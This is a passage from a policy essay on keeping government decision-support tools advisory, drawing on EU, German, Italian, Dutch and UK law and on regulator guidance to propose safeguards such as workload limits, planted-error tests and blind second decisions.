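This protection is limited. German courts treat most open-ended words, such as "necessary", as having one correct meaning that judges can fully review, so an official who applies them usually has no margin of judgment under German law. Social benefits also have their own rule. Section 31a of Book X of the Social Code permits fully automated decisions if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case, and it does not expressly exclude discretion. But the agency must consider important facts from the applicant that the automatic procedure would miss.

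Neither section covers an official who signs whatever a tool recommends, because the decision is then not fully automated. German courts can overturn such a decision on the older ground that the official failed to exercise discretion. The reasons given for a discretionary decision should also show which considerations guided the official, and a letter that only repeated the tool's result would not show this.

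Italy's Law 132 of 2025 also applies to advice. As enacted, Article 14 allows public bodies to use AI only to support their decisions, and requires them to respect the decision-making power of the person in charge. That person remains solely responsible for any decision in which the public body used AI. Public bodies must also let those affected know how the system works and make its use traceable. Unlike the German provision, the article does not distinguish discretionary decisions from routine ones.

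Traceability could help an Italian applicant prove that a tool influenced a refusal, which is very difficult for applicants to the Home Office. But the article does not specify how much of the file the responsible official must read or how much time the agency must allow for reading it. An official could therefore be solely responsible for a decision without having had a realistic chance to check the advice behind it.

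## Keeping a tool advisory in daily use

Laws that make an official responsible for a decision assume that the official can recognise bad advice. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that officials often cannot. Green surveyed 41 policies, including laws and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stressed that people keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. In Green's view, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect.

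### Green's critique and its limits

People often reject a tool's good recommendations and accept its bad ones. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. Green argues that an agency adopts a tool because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its errors, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

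Green also objects that promising human oversight makes faulty tools look acceptable and shifts the blame for their errors. For example, police in Detroit arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a poor investigation, despite having acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green would require an agency to show in advance, in a public report, that the tool suits the decision and that staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. If a decision needs a lot of discretion, Green would allow only a trustworthy tool, and only as far as research shows that it improves officials' decisions.

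Green's critique is too sweeping for tools whose output officials can check. Much of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which an official cannot check directly. But an official can compare a payment date on the screen with the one in the file. The law students in Los Angeles, who had links to the original papers, caught most of their assistant's mistakes. Green also acknowledges that child-protection workers in Allegheny County overrode many faulty scores.

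The argument about blame does not depend on how well officials check the tool's advice, because managers choose the tool and set the workload. Better checking also does not justify using a tool whose purpose is unjust.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, shares many of Green's doubts. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and co-authors. The person overseeing the system needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. An agency has to turn these conditions into working rules, starting before the official sees any advice.

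### Before the advice appears

A written statement of purpose should set out what the tool is for and what officials may not do with it. A case finder, for example, might help officials find earlier decisions on the same legal question, but they should not use its results to estimate a claimant's chances.

Such rules are easy to ignore. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, examined automated recruitment tools in *Meaningful human involvement*. Most employers believed that the tools only supported their decisions, and many suppliers had not designed or marketed them for making decisions. But managers often concentrated on high-scoring candidates and were unlikely to review the answers of low-scoring ones, so the same tool was advisory for some candidates and in effect decisive for others. Benefit offices work differently, but an official with too many files could easily do the same.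 Software can enforce some limits better than instructions can. For example, when the SSA used predictions to order its queue, it hid the scores from people who did not need them.

If the tool gives a recommendation or score, the official can record a provisional decision before seeing it. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's use of advice. The agency can also compare the official's first view, the advice and the final decision. The pilot of the Danish Decision Support tool worked this way, so researchers know how often social workers changed their scores.

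Requiring officials to reach a view of the case before they see a tool's output is a less practical safeguard when the output is a summary. They would need to read the transcript first, and the summary would then save little time. An official who conducted the interview could instead note its main points straight afterwards and compare the summary with those notes.

### While the official decides

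Officials need the original documents, including those the tool did not use, and an explanation of the tool's advice is a poor substitute for them. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. Wrong recommendations with simple, limited explanations made their choices significantly less accurate.

Officials also need time to read the documents and authority to disagree. Advisers in the Polish job centres had formal authority to change the computer's profiles, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were supposed to review automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but many did not, partly because their targets rewarded the number of notices issued.

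Pressure from an employer need not be explicit. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals, some of whom received recommendations from a fair system and others from a biased one. According to the EDPS, the professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the biased ones and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

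The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that people who supervise automated systems have a maximum workload per shift and the power to halt the whole system without reprisal. It gives no figure for the maximum workload, but an agency could set one by timing officials as they read a sample of files without the tool.

The EDPS checklist also recommends recording and analysing every override. This is useful, but recording only overrides makes agreeing the easier choice. It is better to ask officials, whether they agree with the tool or override it, which fact decided the claim and where it is in the file. For the cargo bike, the answer might be "no car, and the physiotherapist's letter on page 12". "I agree with the recommendation" would not be enough. Officials may still learn to write stock answers, so somebody has to read a sample.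 Officials using a case finder need only cite the decisions they relied on, which respects the LEGALESE team's objection to making caseworkers justify ignoring a match.

### Review and withdrawal

When the law or policy changes, a named person should check which outputs depend on the old rule and tell officials before they next use the tool. A software update also calls for a review. The EDPS points out that a change in a system's logic can make earlier training obsolete.

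The agency should decide in advance when it will suspend the tool, because stopping becomes harder once it has spent money and reorganised its work. It could suspend the tool if officials miss more than a certain share of serious errors in a test, or if a new policy makes the advice unreliable. The British Home Office dropped its visa tool only after a legal challenge. The agency also needs enough staff who can still decide cases without the tool, or it won't be able to switch it off.

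EDPS adds that a system needing frequent correction to avoid harm should not be used until its developers have fixed it. That rule is sensible for an error-prone score but fits a case finder less well, because an official who rejects eight of ten matches may still have found two useful precedents.

### Why an agreement rate proves little

Suppose a tool recommends "grant" or "refuse" in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100 of them. Officials override it 50 times, so they agree with it in 95 per cent of cases. An override of a wrong recommendation removes an error, while an override of a right one adds an error:

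errors left = tool's errors + overrides − 2 × overrides that correct an error

| Overrides that correct an error | Overrides that add an error | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 25 | 25 | 100 |
| 5 (about what chance would give) | 45 | 140 |
| 0 | 50 | 150 |

The agreement rate is 95 per cent in every row. Officials improve on the tool only if more than half of their overrides are right.

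An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases, according to EDPS. This figure alone does not show whether they relied on it too much, because it does not show whether the other 5 per cent were the right cases to override.

A minimum override rate would make decisions worse. If the tool were wrong in 10 of the 1,000 cases and officials had to override 50, they would introduce at least 40 errors by overriding correct advice, even if they caught all 10 of the tool's mistakes. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's draft guidance more sensibly treated the override rate as a "starting point", according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025). If nobody has disagreed with a tool in thousands of cases, the agency should find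 out why.

### Better ways to measure oversight

Planted errors directly test whether officials notice bad advice. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray scans and tells screeners whether they missed one. PPC Land reports that the Dutch draft proposed similar tests, likening them to mystery shopping, and the EDPS checklist also includes them.

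An agency could test whether officials catch errors in the tool's summaries by copying a closed asylum file, leaving the opposition leaflets out of the summary and putting the copy in an official's queue. It would have to stop the resulting decision before it affected anyone. Some test files should contain correct advice, or an official who distrusted everything would get a perfect score. The agency also needs a fair number of tests, because if officials catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 86 per cent.

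This method works for missing facts, wrong dates and outdated policies, but not for questions with two possible lawful answers, because the agency would have to decide which answer to count as the error.

Blind second decisions suit those questions better. Another official decides the same file without seeing the advice or the first decision. EDPS contrasts this with the more usual arrangement, in which the second person reviews the first decision and may defer to it.

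Suppose assisted and unassisted officials disagree on 30 per cent of files. The tool may account for little of this, because two unassisted officials might disagree on 28 per cent of the same files, a figure that Mascini's experiment makes plausible. The agency therefore needs a second unassisted decision on at least some of them. Fewer disagreements among assisted officials would show that the tool makes decisions more consistent, but not that it makes them better. To judge that, somebody would still have to read the files on which assisted and unassisted officials differ.

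An agency can use the random sample of unassisted cases described earlier to find out whether the tool helps overall. It can also test staff without the tool, as the EDPS recommends, to see whether they are losing the skills they would need if the agency withdrew it.

Appeal results cost less to collect but are easy to misread. Suppose officials refuse 1,000 claims from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
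|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 200 | 50 |
| Successful appeals | 60 | 25 |
| Share of refusals overturned (per cent) | 6 | 2.5 |
| Share of appeals that succeed (per cent) | 30 | 50 |

Group A looks worse treated on one measure and group B on the other. Many people in group B with good claims may not have appealed, or only those with the strongest claims may have done so. An agency should publish both rates, and its blind second decisions should include some refusals that nobody appealed.

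### What the law and regulators ask for

Article 14 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

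These duties cover several of the conditions above, but neither article sets a workload limit or requires an agency to test whether its officials catch errors. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) similarly finds that neither law adequately covers the quality of oversight or how the people responsible for it fit into an organisation's governance.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation text, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), gives more practical advice on people, technology, process and governance, and draws on Article 14 to clarify what the GDPR requires. Under the final version, published in July 2025, assessors should consider all relevant factors, not just those the algorithm used, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

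The authority has since referred to this guidance in a letter to the Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst) about software that selects people for checks. According to the Belastingdienst's response, one of the authority's concerns was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the Belastingdienst could not yet show that it did. An agency without good records may be unable to tell which is true.

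The British regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out five criteria for meaningful involvement. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
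- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The ICO applies these criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks can measure how well officials review cases, but they cannot replace the review, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. The ICO also tells organisations to record how a human reviewer was involved in each decision, which avoids the imbalance of recording only overrides.

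The guidance is not final. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, the ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. British agencies may also have less reason to follow it than before. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London councils, points out that under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 an agency no longer always has to involve a person beforehand for a decision to be lawful. Agencies still have that reason to follow the guidance if the decision uses sensitive data.

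### Seven Dutch principles and a public register

The Dutch immigration service has adopted seven principles for AI. As the IND summarises them, it will:

1. train staff who work with AI
2. use AI only to support its aims and work processes
3. check in advance that a system is legally and ethically sound
4. make someone responsible for the system throughout its life
5. reduce bias and incorrect use
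6. leave every government decision to a person who can explain it and whose involvement is meaningful
7. publish information about its systems, even when the law does not require this

These are good principles, and the fourth is especially useful because an old tool can easily end up with nobody in charge of it. But the IND's summary gives no method for measuring whether staff understand a system or whether their involvement is meaningful.

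The entry for Case Matcher in the Algorithm Register shows the same gap. It explains the tool's purpose, ranking method and rules of use in more detail than most agencies offer. But it has no figures on how often officials use the tool, how many have completed the training, or how often they copy reasoning that is out of date. The field for an impact assessment is also empty, though someone may still have assessed the tool. According to the entry, several experts always read and assess each new application. That could catch many mistakes, but the entry does not mention whether the experts reach their views independently.

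A public register is still valuable because outsiders can compare its description of a tool with what happens in practice. Warmerdam's interviews, for example, showed that not every officer had received the training the register requires. The government could make such comparisons easier by adding to each entry the date and result of the latest test and the conditions under which the agency would withdraw the tool.

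### Evidence and cost

Researchers have tested only some of these safeguards, and seldom one at a time.

| Safeguard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| First judgment before advice | Experiments show benefits, but it can make some useful corrections less likely |
| Links to source documents | Good results in Los Angeles, where the experiment did not isolate the effect of the links |
| Freedom to depart without approval | Part of the successful Colorado trial, which did not test it separately |
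| Training about automation bias | Reduces the bias but does not remove it |
| Planted errors | In use at airports, but EDPS gives no results for official decisions |
| Workload limits and power to halt the tool | Recommended by EDPS; failures such as Robodebt make the need plausible |
| Reasons for following as well as departing | Consistent with the ICO's advice on records, but untested in the experiments described here |

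Each safeguard also uses up some of the time the tool saves. In the Home Office pilot, a summary saved officials an average of 23 minutes per case. That saving would fall to 12 minutes if an official spent three minutes noting the main points of the interview, six checking passages in the transcript and two recording the fact that decided the claim.

Blind second decisions take more staff time, but the time per case depends on the agency's caseload. If a decision takes four hours, 400 second decisions a year take 1,600 hours. For an agency with 70,000 cases, that is less than a minute and a half per case. For the Danish Appeals Board, with about 800 section 41 complaints a year, it is about two hours per case. A small agency may have to make fewer second decisions and accept less certain results, or share the work with similar agencies.

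A tool that improves decisions can be worth having even if the safeguards use up all the time it saves. But an agency that buys a tool mainly to clear a backlog will be tempted to raise its daily targets as soon as a pilot shows a saving. If the Home Office raised its targets to use up all 23 minutes, officials would have to take the 11 minutes for these safeguards from the rest of the case.
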